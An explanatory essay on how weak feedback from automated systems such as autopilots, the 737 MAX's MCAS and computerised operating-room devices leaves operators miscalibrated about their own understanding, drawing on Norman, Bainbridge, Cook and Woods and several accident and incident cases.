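# How weak feedback from automated systems leaves operators wrong about what they understand

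## What it means for an operator to be well calibrated

People who supervise automated machinery, such as airline pilots with an autopilot or anaesthetists with a computer-controlled drug pump, often have a partly wrong idea of how it works. Hardly anyone understands a complicated device completely, but in the early 1990s a group of researchers began to report a more troubling problem, that these operators frequently do not know where their idea is wrong. One explanation is that when an automated system gives poor feedback, its operators seldom see anything that contradicts them, so they do not notice the gaps in their understanding and remain more confident than they should be. The psychologist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that automation gives too little feedback, and studies of physicians and pilots by Richard Cook, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and colleagues then connected poor feedback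 with misplaced confidence.

### Feedback, modes and mental models

An *operator* is the person who uses or supervises an automated system and must step in when it fails. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it behind a slower vehicle, is a convenient example because its operator is an ordinary driver.

*Feedback* is what a system shows its operator about its state (what it is set to do) and its behaviour (what it is doing and why). A dashboard light showing that cruise control is on is feedback about state. A symbol that appears when the radar has detected a car ahead is feedback about behaviour, because it shows the driver why their own car is slowing. *Observability* is how easily the operator can tell from the feedback what the system is doing and what it will do next. More feedback does not guarantee more observability, because a dashboard could display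 every radar reading and the driver could still not know whether the car is about to brake.

A *mode* is a setting that determines how the system responds to the same input or situation. For example, when a car with both ordinary and adaptive cruise control closes on a slow lorry, it holds its speed in the ordinary mode and brakes in the adaptive one. *Mode awareness* means knowing both which mode is active and what the system will do in it. A driver who correctly reads "adaptive" on the dashboard but wrongly believes that the system will brake for a stationary car lacks the second part. If the car then fails to brake for one, the driver experiences an *automation surprise*, in which the system does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. Sometimes the surprise comes late because of *silent compensation*, in which the system corrects a growing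 problem without any indication to the operator, who learns of it only when the correction is no longer enough.

The driver's belief about stationary cars is part of a *mental model*, the operator's own picture of how the system works. In *Operating at the Sharp End*, a chapter on human error that draws its cases from anaesthesia, Cook and Woods (1994) call a mental model with gaps or errors "buggy".

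### Two kinds of calibration

*Knowledge calibration* is the match between how well operators think they understand a system and how well they actually understand it. It is separate from how much they know. A driver who has owned a car for a day, and who knows they don't know how it responds to stationary vehicles, is well calibrated despite knowing little about it. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) also warn against confusing calibration with expertise.

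*Trust calibration* is the match between how far operators rely on a system and how reliable it is in the case at hand. Lee and See (2004), in the standard review *Trust in automation*, define it slightly differently, as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust does not fully determine. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe how specific trust can be. An operator whose trust has high "functional specificity" trusts one mode more than another when that mode is better. Trust with high "temporal specificity" changes with the circumstances, for instance dropping when heavy rain degrades the sensors. A driver's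 trust in cruise control could be about right on average over a year but too high on a wet evening.

Either kind of calibration can be good while the other is poor. A driver might have a confident but mistaken theory of how the radar works, yet switch the system off in heavy rain because the dealer said to. His reliance matches the system's reliability, but his knowledge calibration is bad. Another driver might know exactly which situations he does not understand, yet leave the system on in all of them out of laziness. Lee and See give a reason to expect the first pattern fairly often, since in their account trust guides reliance when the automation's complexity makes full understanding impractical. A gap in an operator's mental model is therefore not automatically dangerous, but it becomes so when the operator has to predict the system, or take over from it, in the part of its behaviour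 that the gap covers.

Surveys show that drivers who know more about driver assistance do not necessarily rate their knowledge higher or trust the systems more. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping ADAS Comprehension* (2023) compared the quarter of respondents who knew most about adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance with the quarter who knew least. The two groups rated their own knowledge about equally, so self-rating was a poor guide to understanding. The better-informed group also trusted the systems less. Judging whether their lower trust was better calibrated would require comparing it with how reliably the systems perform on the roads where these people drive.

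Confidence can also fall short of knowledge. *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) describes a group of new owners of adaptive cruise control who knew a good deal about the system but had little confidence in their knowledge. Understanding improved over the first six months of ownership, mostly because drivers learned more about the system's limitations. Ordinary use therefore sometimes closes gaps in understanding, and any explanation of why gaps persist has to allow for that.

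### How to measure overconfidence

The usual measures of calibration come from laboratory psychology, where people answer questions and say how sure they are. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981), 71 people recruited through an advertisement in a student newspaper each answered 200 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. For each answer, they gave the probability that it was correct, from 0.5 (a pure guess) to 1.0 (certainty). People are well calibrated on this test if they are right 70% of the times they say 0.7, 90% of the times they say 0.9, and so on.

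Two numbers summarise the result. *Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus the share of answers that were correct, so a negative value means underconfidence. The *calibration index* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level:

index = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (cₖ − aₖ)²

N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number given at confidence level k, cₖ is the confidence at that level, and aₖ is the share of those answers that were correct. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

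An invented example shows the arithmetic. A pilot answers 20 questions about what an autopilot will do in various situations.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |

The invented pilot's mean confidence is 0.90 and the share correct is 12 out of 20, or 0.60, so overconfidence is 0.30. The calibration index is (10 × 0.0625 + 10 × 0.1225) / 20 = 0.0925, which indicates poor calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff regarded 0.010 as the upper limit for calling someone "pretty well calibrated", and the worst index they had ever seen over 200 questions was 0.115.

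Two measures are needed because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed some of their subjects the records of two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, who each got 72 of 100 questions right. Paul's confidence matched his accuracy at every level. Baruch was right on 60% of the answers he called pure guesses and on only 80% of those he called certain. His mean confidence was also 0.72, so his overconfidence is zero, but his calibration index, calculated from his record, is 0.018. An operator like Baruch would look fine on average but be wrong one time in five when certain, which is presumably when operators stop checking the instruments.

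The index can never be negative, so chance mismatches between confidence and accuracy raise it. This is a problem in studies of operators, who are hard to recruit and can sit through only so many simulated emergencies. A pilot with exactly the right confidence who gave ten answers at 0.95 and ten at 0.85 would score about 0.009 on average by chance alone, close to the limit for good calibration. A handful of test situations per person is enough to show that someone was confident and wrong, but not to rank operators precisely.

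The laboratory results also provide a baseline for overconfidence without automation. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 71 subjects answered questions on topics such as the function of the spleen. Their mean overconfidence was 0.10 and their mean index was 0.031, and all but five were overconfident. Three pages of instructions explaining calibration made no difference. We should therefore expect some overconfidence in pilots or physicians whatever their equipment displays, and finding it does not by itself show that the equipment caused it.

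### Why gaps could stay hidden

Cook and Woods list three factors that "could contribute" to miscalibration. Operators can work around gaps in their understanding by sticking to a few well-practised methods. Situations that would expose those gaps may be rare. The availability of feedback, its form, and the attention needed to process it can also affect calibration.

Experience corrects an operator's mistaken belief about a system only if several things happen. The system must do something the operator didn't expect, and the feedback must make the difference visible. The operator, who is probably busy, must then notice the difference and trace it to the mistaken belief instead of dismissing it as a glitch. Workarounds and rarity prevent the contradiction from arising at all. A driver who never uses cruise control in town, for example, never finds out what it does at a queue of stationary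 cars. When a contradiction does arise, poor feedback hides it. If the display looks the same whether or not the system is acting as the operator believes, the operator keeps the belief and may hold it a little more firmly.

Only the last of these factors concerns feedback. Operators of a system with an excellent display could still be miscalibrated if they used only three familiar functions and nothing unusual ever happened. The factors probably also compound one another, because operators need to learn more from each situation that reveals a gap in their understanding when such situations are rare.

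Cook and Woods support their argument about feedback with laboratory work on calibration, citing a 1986 paper by Wagenaar and Keren. Feedback in calibration training is usually a report of which answers a person got right and how their confidence compared with their accuracy. A cockpit or dashboard display instead shows the state of a machine, and it tests the operator's knowledge only if the operator had already formed an expectation that the display could contradict. The laboratory results therefore lend the argument some plausibility, but less than the shared word "feedback" suggests.

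In a longer version of the same discussion, Woods and colleagues write that weak feedback about a device's state and behaviour limits operators' ability to correct their mental models over time and to learn how to read the indications that the device does give. A device that looks simple makes matters worse, because it leaves users unaware that there is anything they have failed to understand. They also conclude that miscalibrated operators under-report problems with their equipment, which means that a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that the feedback is adequate.

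### What would have to be true

Cook and Woods state that studies of pilots and physicians found a relationship between poor feedback and miscalibration. They give no figure for its strength, and "relationship" could mean anything from a measured correlation to an observation that both problems occurred in the same setting. The full claim has three parts, each of which could be wrong on its own: the feedback was poor, the operators were miscalibrated, and the poor feedback caused the miscalibration.

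To show that feedback was poor, someone has to examine the device and establish which states and changes of state it fails to display, or displays in a form that operators cannot readily use. This judgement has to be independent of the operators' mistakes. Woods and colleagues come close to breaking this rule when they write that a flawed mental model is more likely to indicate poor device design, by which they mean low observability, than some inadequacy in the user. This is a reasonable corrective to blaming users, but it would be circular as evidence, because it infers the poor feedback from the misunderstanding that poor feedback is supposed to explain.

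Miscalibration is harder to establish than error. An operator who does the wrong thing may have a buggy model, or may know the right answer but fail to recall it, which Cook and Woods call inert knowledge. They describe an anaesthetist who treated a patient as having too much fluid in the circulation when high blood sugar and a diuretic had left too little. Afterwards he could explain how these factors interact. Cook and Woods conclude that the record of the case is not enough to determine whether his model was buggy, his knowledge was inert, or his attention was taken up by the patient's low oxygen and high blood pressure. Even if we knew which it was, we still wouldn't know how confident he was.

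Confidence has to be recorded before the outcome is known. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, summarise experiments in which people who had learned how an event turned out misremembered what they had known beforehand. Even an honest account given afterwards may not describe overconfidence in the sense that the index measures. After the pilot studies, some participants said things like "I never knew that I did not know this", and that they had never thought about the situation. These remarks are good evidence of an undiscovered gap, but a pilot who has never considered a question has not assigned 95% confidence to a wrong answer, and might well say "I'm not sure" if asked. Cook and Woods treat being unaware of a gap and being overconfident as one condition, but the two may need different remedies. A prompt to think about the case could be enough for the pilot who had never considered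 it, while the pilot with a firm wrong belief needs something to contradict it.

The natural way to test whether weak feedback causes miscalibration is to change the display while keeping the automation, training and situations the same, and to record operators' confidence and accuracy under both displays. Without such a comparison, other explanations remain possible. Complicated automation is harder to display well and harder to understand, so it could cause both poor feedback and miscalibration. Confidence might also affect feedback, if operators who are sure of themselves look at the display less and so get less out of it. And confidence can change while the information stays the same. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe an earlier experiment in which asking people to write down reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong made them less overconfident.

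## Norman's argument and the accidents it rests on

By the late 1980s many engineers and psychologists blamed accidents in high-risk industries on "overautomation". They argued that machines had taken over so much of the work that the people in charge lost their skills and no longer knew what was going on. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) agreed with most of these observations but not with the diagnosis. In his view the machines did their normal work well, and the trouble came from how little they showed the crew while doing it. He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting on human factors, and it was published in 1990.

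### How silent compensation leaves a crew unprepared

Norman starts from the idea that people build their mental model of a device entirely from its "system image", his term for the information available from the device, its surroundings and the instructions. After they give an automated device a command, they can update that model only through feedback.

People who work a machine by hand get a good deal of feedback just from doing the work. A pilot who flies manually compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing and corrects the difference, so if one wing gets heavy, the pilot feels the effort of holding it up. When an autopilot makes the corrections, the pilot is "out of the loop" and learns of the heavy wing only if something in the cockpit shows it. Norman borrows a similar example from Shoshana Zuboff's study of a paper mill. Operators who used to walk the floor, smelling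 and hearing the process, now sat in a soundproofed glass room above it, where their meters gave them less information than they had gotten on the floor.

This isolation becomes dangerous when the autopilot compensates for a problem without any signal to the crew. Once the autopilot can correct no further, the crew has to diagnose a problem that is already well advanced while they are losing control of the aircraft.

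Norman's argument explains why a crew may not know what is happening on a particular flight, but its implications for calibration are less clear. A pilot who doesn't know that a fuel tank is leaking has an out-of-date picture of the aircraft that day, whereas a pilot who doesn't know that the autopilot cannot move the rudder has a buggy mental model that will persist on later flights. Norman's cases mostly concern out-of-date pictures. He connects feedback with lasting misunderstandings only briefly, when he remarks that people need it to learn how a system responds to the variety of situations it will meet, and he does not discuss how sure operators are of what they believe.

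### A worked example

When a controller silently compensates for a disturbance, the operator can be late to notice it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a disturbance starts at zero and grows by 1 unit a minute, and that the controller can absorb up to 20 units. The operator's instruments show only the deviation, the part of the disturbance the controller has failed to absorb, so they show nothing wrong for the first 20 minutes.

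| Minute | Disturbance | Deviation on the instruments | Share of the controller's capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 75% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 22 | 22 | 2 | 100% |

For 20 minutes the operator sees the same zero as on a day when nothing is wrong. A display of the effort in use would read 25% at minute 5 and 50% at minute 10, so the operator could work out that the controller would reach its limit at minute 20. Without such a display, even switching the controller off early is risky, because an operator who does so at minute 15 suddenly has 15 units to deal with, without having noticed them build up.

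### The China Airlines 747

Norman's clearest case of silent compensation is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that was crossing the Pacific in February 1985 when its outer right engine lost power. In his account, the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet. The pilots regained control, and two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

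The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, had the flight recorder's data. The figures in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) support Norman's account of what the autopilot did. The third column below divides the control wheel's angle by 22.9°, the furthest the autopilot could turn it.

| Time | Control wheel | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank of the aircraft |
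|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | 31% | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 87% | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 100% | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | 100% | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 96% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left, captain disconnects autopilot | | 64° right |

Norman was wrong about the crew, though. The flight engineer saw that the engine was not responding and told the captain that it had flamed out, so they knew the cause from early on. But they missed how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the wings level. It could use the ailerons and spoilers on the wings but not the rudder, which pilots learn to use when an engine fails. The captain left the autopilot on and concentrated on the falling airspeed. The NTSB found that, apart from the airspeed, only the turning control wheel showed that the situation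 was getting worse, and the wheel was not part of his regular instrument scan. The investigators concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

Silent compensation explains only part of this sequence. The aircraft was banking to the right from about 10:13:58, and the attitude indicator, directly beside the airspeed indicator, showed it, but the captain did not notice for almost a minute. The NTSB therefore named his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also thought the crew had "more than enough time", because the same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days without any upset. The comparison is rough because the logbook entries for those flights do not show whether the crews left the autopilot on.

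A display of the autopilot's effort would have passed 50% at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit, and at least a minute and a half before the captain disconnected it. But he might not have looked at it, since he missed a 45° bank on the instrument next to the one he was watching.

The NTSB also wrote that an experienced 747 captain should have known that the autopilot did not control the rudder. A flight recorder can't show whether the captain misunderstood the autopilot or knew how it worked but failed to apply that knowledge.

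### The fuel leak, and what Norman concedes

Norman took his fuel-leak case from a report an airline captain filed with NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1987. Shortly after a three-engined aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer mentioned that the level in tank 3 was dropping even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The first officer disconnected the autopilot on the captain's instruction, and the aircraft began to roll. The second officer came back and reported fuel streaming off the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for this without any of the crew noticing.

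Norman concedes that the crews in his cases technically had the information they needed. Autopilots of this kind moved the pilots' own controls, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel turn. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal replay of the leak in a full-motion Boeing 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. The group decided afterwards that the wheel was not a very salient cue. One informal run is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that pilots would notice the wheel if warned about it.

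The concession changes what "lack of feedback" means. Norman's complaint is that nothing drew the crew's attention to the information, which is a problem of observability rather than missing data. But the argument is circular unless someone judges the wheel a poor cue for some reason other than that crews missed it, and the simulator group gave its verdict only after the second officer had missed it.

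### An autopilot and a first officer

In Norman's two thought experiments, a captain hands over the flying to either an autopilot or a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's point of view, both are a kind of automation. If a wing gradually becomes heavy, the autopilot compensates and the crew finds out only by chance. Norman expects that the first officer would probably remark "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason. Because the captain has delegated the same task in both cases, Norman attributes the different outcomes to the running commentary rather than to delegation. The fuel leak gives his argument some support. The second officer had no idea why his reading was odd, but mentioning it was enough to make the captain investigate.

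Human colleagues do not always talk, however, as Norman's remaining case shows. On a foggy night in June 1979, an Air New England commuter aircraft crashed in woods 1.5 nautical miles short of the runway at Hyannis, on Cape Cod, and the captain died. The first officer testified that he had made nearly all the required callouts, including one that they were below the minimum height, and that the captain had acknowledged none of them. The silence did not alarm him, because the captain hardly ever answered. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired him.

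Norman writes that the first officer failed to notice that the captain was incapacitated, possibly even dead from a heart attack. According to the probable cause reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, however, the investigators could not determine conclusively why the crew failed to react. They believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired him, and they also blamed poor coordination between the two men. Because the captain was also silent when he was well, his silence could not have shown the first officer that anything was wrong.

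The first officer was not unusually slow, either. Norman cites an earlier United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

Norman uses the Cape Cod crash to argue, correctly, that the same breakdown can happen without automation. The crash also suggests that the talkative first officer in his thought experiment is a best case, so an autopilot should be compared with first officers as they actually behave. Norman did announce plans for a formal experiment on the two situations and a careful replication of the fuel leak.

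### Why designers leave feedback out

Norman explains the missing feedback mainly by the fact that the automation doesn't need it. A designer asked to make a device hold a course is finished once it does, and displaying how hard the device is working doesn't help it hold the course. The omission matters because equipment fails and unexpected events are certain to occur eventually. If the equipment could handle everything, there would be no need for an operator, and therefore no need for feedback.

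Good feedback is hard to design. Designers who gave every instrument its own alarm mostly irritated people. Norman wanted feedback that was continual but unobtrusive, more like normal cockpit conversation, and he admitted that nobody knew how to build it. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report an unusual wheel angle or an unexplained loss of fuel. The difficulty was detecting the next anomaly, in some other system, that nobody had thought to program for. A machine needs some representation of what the fuel settings imply to detect, without a rule for that specific case, that one tank is draining when only another should be in use. It also needs what Norman calls "a monitoring of its own monitoring abilities" to detect that its own corrections are growing.

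This is why he thought the automation of the time had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over the flying, but it could not handle every abnormality or tell the crew which ones it was failing to handle. With less intelligent automation, the pilots would do more of the flying and get feedback from doing it. More intelligent automation would report its difficulties much as a good first officer does.

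The choice between less intelligence and more seems too stark for Norman's own cases. A gauge showing the autopilot's wheel angle as a percentage of its limit would need hardly more intelligence than a fuel gauge. Its needle would move for any disturbance that the autopilot was correcting with the wheel, whether the cause was a dead engine or a leaking tank. The gauge would not identify the cause, though, and Norman is probably right that diagnosis takes a more intelligent machine.

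### Bainbridge's diagnosis

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described silent compensation six years before Norman, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control, and she recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". But this was one item in a long list, most of which concerns the job that automation leaves to the operator.

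She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks are harder than they look. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may set the process oscillating. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this. Watching is difficult because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If the designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to check its decisions.

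If Bainbridge is right, better feedback would help less than Norman hoped. She doubted that operators would watch a screen if the automatic control hardly ever failed. She also suggested that a very clear display might teach operators less about the process, because people remember best what they have had to think about. Knowledge calibration would suffer if operators with the clearer display also felt more confident, though she did not discuss confidence.

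The 747 accident fits either diagnosis. Nothing prominent showed the captain how much the autopilot was correcting, as Norman would stress. But the captain had also never had an engine fail in flight outside a simulator, his work on the flight had been mostly routine monitoring, and his airline's simulator course did not include recovery from unusual attitudes. The NTSB thought that if he had disconnected the autopilot at the first sign of engine trouble, as his training recommended, he would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance because he would have had to correct it himself. Disconnecting the autopilot, which took only a button press, would have amounted to the less intelligent automation Norman describes.

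Norman later moved closer to Bainbridge's position. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a keynote talk on self-driving cars, Norman (2014) described his earlier paper as arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors become complacent. He still wanted a car to warn its driver when it was nearing its limits, but he no longer thought this was enough, since people cannot supervise for long periods with nothing to do. A driver may also have only one or two seconds to react, while a pilot at high altitude has minutes, so a warning that comes only when the car reaches its limit would often be too late. Norman proposed that drivers keep making the high-level decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to travel, while the car handles the precise steering and braking.

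### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing added to make the new aircraft handle like the previous 737. In both accidents, a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

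*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, a study by Barshi, Degani and colleagues led from NASA's Ames Research Center, concentrates on the Lion Air flight. From takeoff the captain's control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, and seconds later alerts showed that the altitude and airspeed readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. One faulty sensor on the captain's side caused all of these warnings, but the pilots had to work that out for themselves. Barshi and colleagues stress that the confusion began before MCAS activated.

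MCAS became active when the crew retracted the flaps. On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally stops a stabiliser that is wrongly pushing the nose down, because a switch under the floor cuts the electric motor. The designers disabled this switch while MCAS was active, since MCAS was meant to work against a pilot pulling back. Pulling therefore stopped the stabiliser if the autopilot was wrongly moving it but not if MCAS was, and the pilots could not tell which was moving it. The designers could predict the aircraft's behaviour exactly, but to the pilots it would have looked random. Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error and suggest that a prominent mode indication, an alert or better education could have made the behaviour predictable to the pilots too.

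The captain still coped for a while, using a thumb switch to undo the effects of 21 successive MCAS activations. He didn't mention this to the first officer, so in this case the captain was the one compensating silently. At one point he had the flaps extended again, which disarmed MCAS. The flight could have landed safely if they had stayed out, but they were retracted with no discussion on the voice transcript. When the captain then handed over the controls, the aircraft was properly trimmed. The first officer may have had no idea how much work was keeping it that way, and did not use the switch enough.

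Poor feedback was only one of the problems. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. They might have learned from a light labelled "MCAS" that something automatic was moving the stabiliser, but not what it was for or how to stop it. The Ethiopian crew also crashed, although they "supposedly knew about MCAS", as Barshi and colleagues put it, and had gone over the procedure for disabling it. Knowing about the system was apparently not enough, though "supposedly" leaves open how well they understood it.

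The remaining problem was how much MCAS could do without the pilots' consent. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods centre their analysis on this problem in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). They describe the general danger as a literal-minded machine, one that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. They call automation "strong" when it has a great deal of authority to act, and "silent" when people cannot easily see what it is doing. In their account of the Ethiopian flight, the aircraft was going so fast that the pilots could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel, and the only option left was to switch the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS. Better feedback might have kept them out of that position, but only if it had come earlier in the flight. If Boeing had limited MCAS to one small movement, the false sensor reading would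 probably have been survivable on both flights, whatever the pilots understood.

The MAX accidents are therefore an awkward example for the claim about calibration. The Lion Air pilots were unaware of a serious gap in their understanding, but it came from what Boeing left out of the manuals and training. They had not spent years using MCAS with a display too poor to correct them.

### Reasoning from accidents

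The hindsight experiments that Woods and Cook summarise are a reason to be a little wary both of the NTSB's confidence that the 747 crew had ample time and of Norman's confidence that a first officer would have spoken up. Barshi and colleagues acknowledge that they built their model of the stabiliser controls after the crashes. They argue that designers could use the same method in advance, which seems plausible, but a designer would not know which small part of the aircraft to model.

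Selection is probably a bigger problem than hindsight. When an autopilot silently corrects for a slight imbalance that later goes away, nobody files a report. If 15 out of 20 accidents involved an autopilot that didn't show how much it was correcting, but 75% of all flights used such an autopilot, accidents would be no more common with it than without it. Norman gives no such figure for ordinary flights. He says that accident rates fell as automation spread, and that people usually credit the automation for it. Autopilots with better feedback might have reduced accidents further, but we can't estimate by how much from three cases chosen to illustrate a problem.

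The accidents also don't show how well calibrated the pilots were. The 747 captain relied on the autopilot more than was warranted, so his trust calibration was poor on that flight. His knowledge calibration is unknown because he gave investigators his account only afterwards. The pilots of both 737s died, so they could give no account.

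## Observation of anaesthetists using computerised devices

Researchers who study operating rooms can watch people use a device and then ask them how they think it works, which the crash investigators could not do. Cook and Woods, both at Ohio State University, did this around 1990 with several newly introduced devices.

The operators in these studies were anaesthetists, observed during surgery but not for surgical technique. During an operation, the anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and breathing, and gives drugs to hold blood pressure and heart rate within safe limits. Microprocessors in drug pumps, ventilators and monitors had recently taken over part of this work.

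### A humidifier that seemed simple

In *Evaluating the Human Engineering of Microprocessor-Controlled Operating Room Devices*, Cook, Potter and colleagues (1991) deliberately chose a device that should have been easy to understand, a heated humidifier that warms and moistens the gas the patient breathes. It had a temperature display, a small message panel and a few buttons.

The researchers first checked the humidifier against published design guidelines for medical devices. About 60 of the 180 criteria applied, and the device met all but eight. The failures were mostly minor, such as a warning in uncoloured lettering on a white case. They then found much more serious problems by testing the device in the laboratory, where they changed the gas flow and the settings, unplugged sensors, and worked out what a user could see and do in each state.

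The humidifier had two modes, warm-up and normal. It ran in warm-up for the first seven to ten minutes, switched to normal, and returned to warm-up whenever someone adjusted the temperature or humidity. The device did not show which mode was active or that it had changed, although the mode determined what the alarms meant.

| Message | Meaning in warm-up mode | Meaning in normal mode |
|---|---|---|
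| LO TEMP | Gas near the patient is warming by less than 0.3° a minute | Gas near the patient is 0.2° below the set temperature |
| HI TEMP | Gas near the patient is cooling by less than 0.3° a minute | Gas near the patient is 0.1° above the set temperature |

Some alarms cleared by themselves when the problem went away. Users had to reset others manually, either by changing the set temperature or by pressing two arrow buttons together. After some of these alarms, the heating stayed off until the user reset the alarm, with no clear indication that the heating was off.

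Woods then interviewed five physicians, one staff member and four trainees, who had used the humidifier for one to two months and had attended the manufacturer's introductory session. None of them knew that it had two modes. Only one knew that the humidity was adjustable, which is unsurprising, because adjusting it meant holding down the "set" and "alarm mute" buttons at the same time. None knew the reset procedures. All five dealt with alarms by switching the humidifier off, or off and on again. When the researchers later watched the device in use over a longer period, the power switch was the only control they saw anyone use.

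Some of the wrong beliefs were quite elaborate. One physician thought the humidifier might be counting the patient's breaths, because its alarm went off when a patient stopped breathing, or at the end of an operation when the anaesthetist was getting the patient to breathe unaided. In fact, gas flow dropped at those moments, which set off the low-temperature alarm. Because the alarm kept sounding when the physician would have expected it to, ordinary use would have strengthened the mistaken theory.

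Another physician always wanted the temperature at 39°C, to make up for the heat the gas lost in the tubing. This was right for the hospital's previous humidifier, but the new one heated the tubing and displayed the temperature at the patient's end, so the correction was unnecessary. Only one of the five knew which of the two temperature probes the display referred to. The mistake came from experience with other equipment, but a label reading "temperature at patient" might have corrected it.

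The study is stronger than the accident reports in one respect, because Cook and colleagues tested the humidifier to establish what it failed to show, rather than inferring poor feedback from users' mistakes. But they asked follow-up questions about the features they had already found error-prone, which is sensible for finding misunderstandings but doesn't reliably measure how common they are. Such questions lower the share of correct answers without necessarily making people less confident, so they tend to exaggerate overconfidence.

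Five people is also a very small sample. Even if 45% of all users had known the reset procedures, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The evidence about confidence is even weaker. The paper reports no confidence ratings, and its claim that the physicians were unaware of gaps in their understanding rests on remarks such as "It's a very simple device to figure out". A physician could think this of the device as a whole and still be unsure about a particular alarm. Some other remarks are hesitant. One physician, describing a frequent alarm, began with "I know exactly what it is", blamed the patient's breathing, and finished with "I'm not sure exactly why".

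Cook and Woods later cited this study for a relationship between poor feedback and miscalibration in physicians. Everyone who used the humidifier got the same feedback, so the study could not test whether miscalibration varied with feedback. The "relationship" is only that both problems were found in the same setting.

### The nitroprusside incident

The humidifier's users could get by with a bad theory of how it worked because switching it off usually solved the problem, but switching off another device made things worse.

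An infusion controller regulates how fast a drug runs from a bag into the patient's vein. The user enters a target in drops per minute. The controller counts the drops falling through a small chamber, compares the count with the target and adjusts the flow. Cook and Woods describe an incident with one during a coronary bypass operation. The team had set up five controllers beforehand. One was for sodium nitroprusside, a powerful drug that lowers blood pressure, and someone had assembled it in a way that allowed unregulated flow. Only a closed stopcock, a valve further along the tubing, held the drug back.

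When the surgeons opened the breastbone, the patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was above 160, and a physician started the nitroprusside at 10 drops a minute.

| What the physicians did | What the device displayed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Started the controller | An alarm and a message indicating no flow | No drug was flowing, because the stopcock was closed |
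| Found the stopcock, opened it and restarted the controller | The same alarm and message | The drug was streaming into the patient, too fast to form drops |
| Saw the blood pressure falling and pressed "off" | Nothing, since the power was off | The drug was still streaming in |
| Searched for the cause of the low blood pressure | A controller that was plainly off | The drug kept running until the bag was nearly empty |

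The first alarm was correct, and the physicians responded to it correctly. The second was false because the sensor measured flow by counting drops. A drop counter reads zero when there is no flow, but also when drops fall so fast that they merge into a continuous stream. The message reported only the harmless condition, no flow, and the physicians had seen the same message a moment earlier, when it was true.

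The overdose was large. The bag held 50 milligrams of the drug in 250 millilitres of fluid, and the team later found it empty. At the rate the physician had set, it should have lasted more than four hours, even if the chamber formed very large drops (ten to the millilitre).

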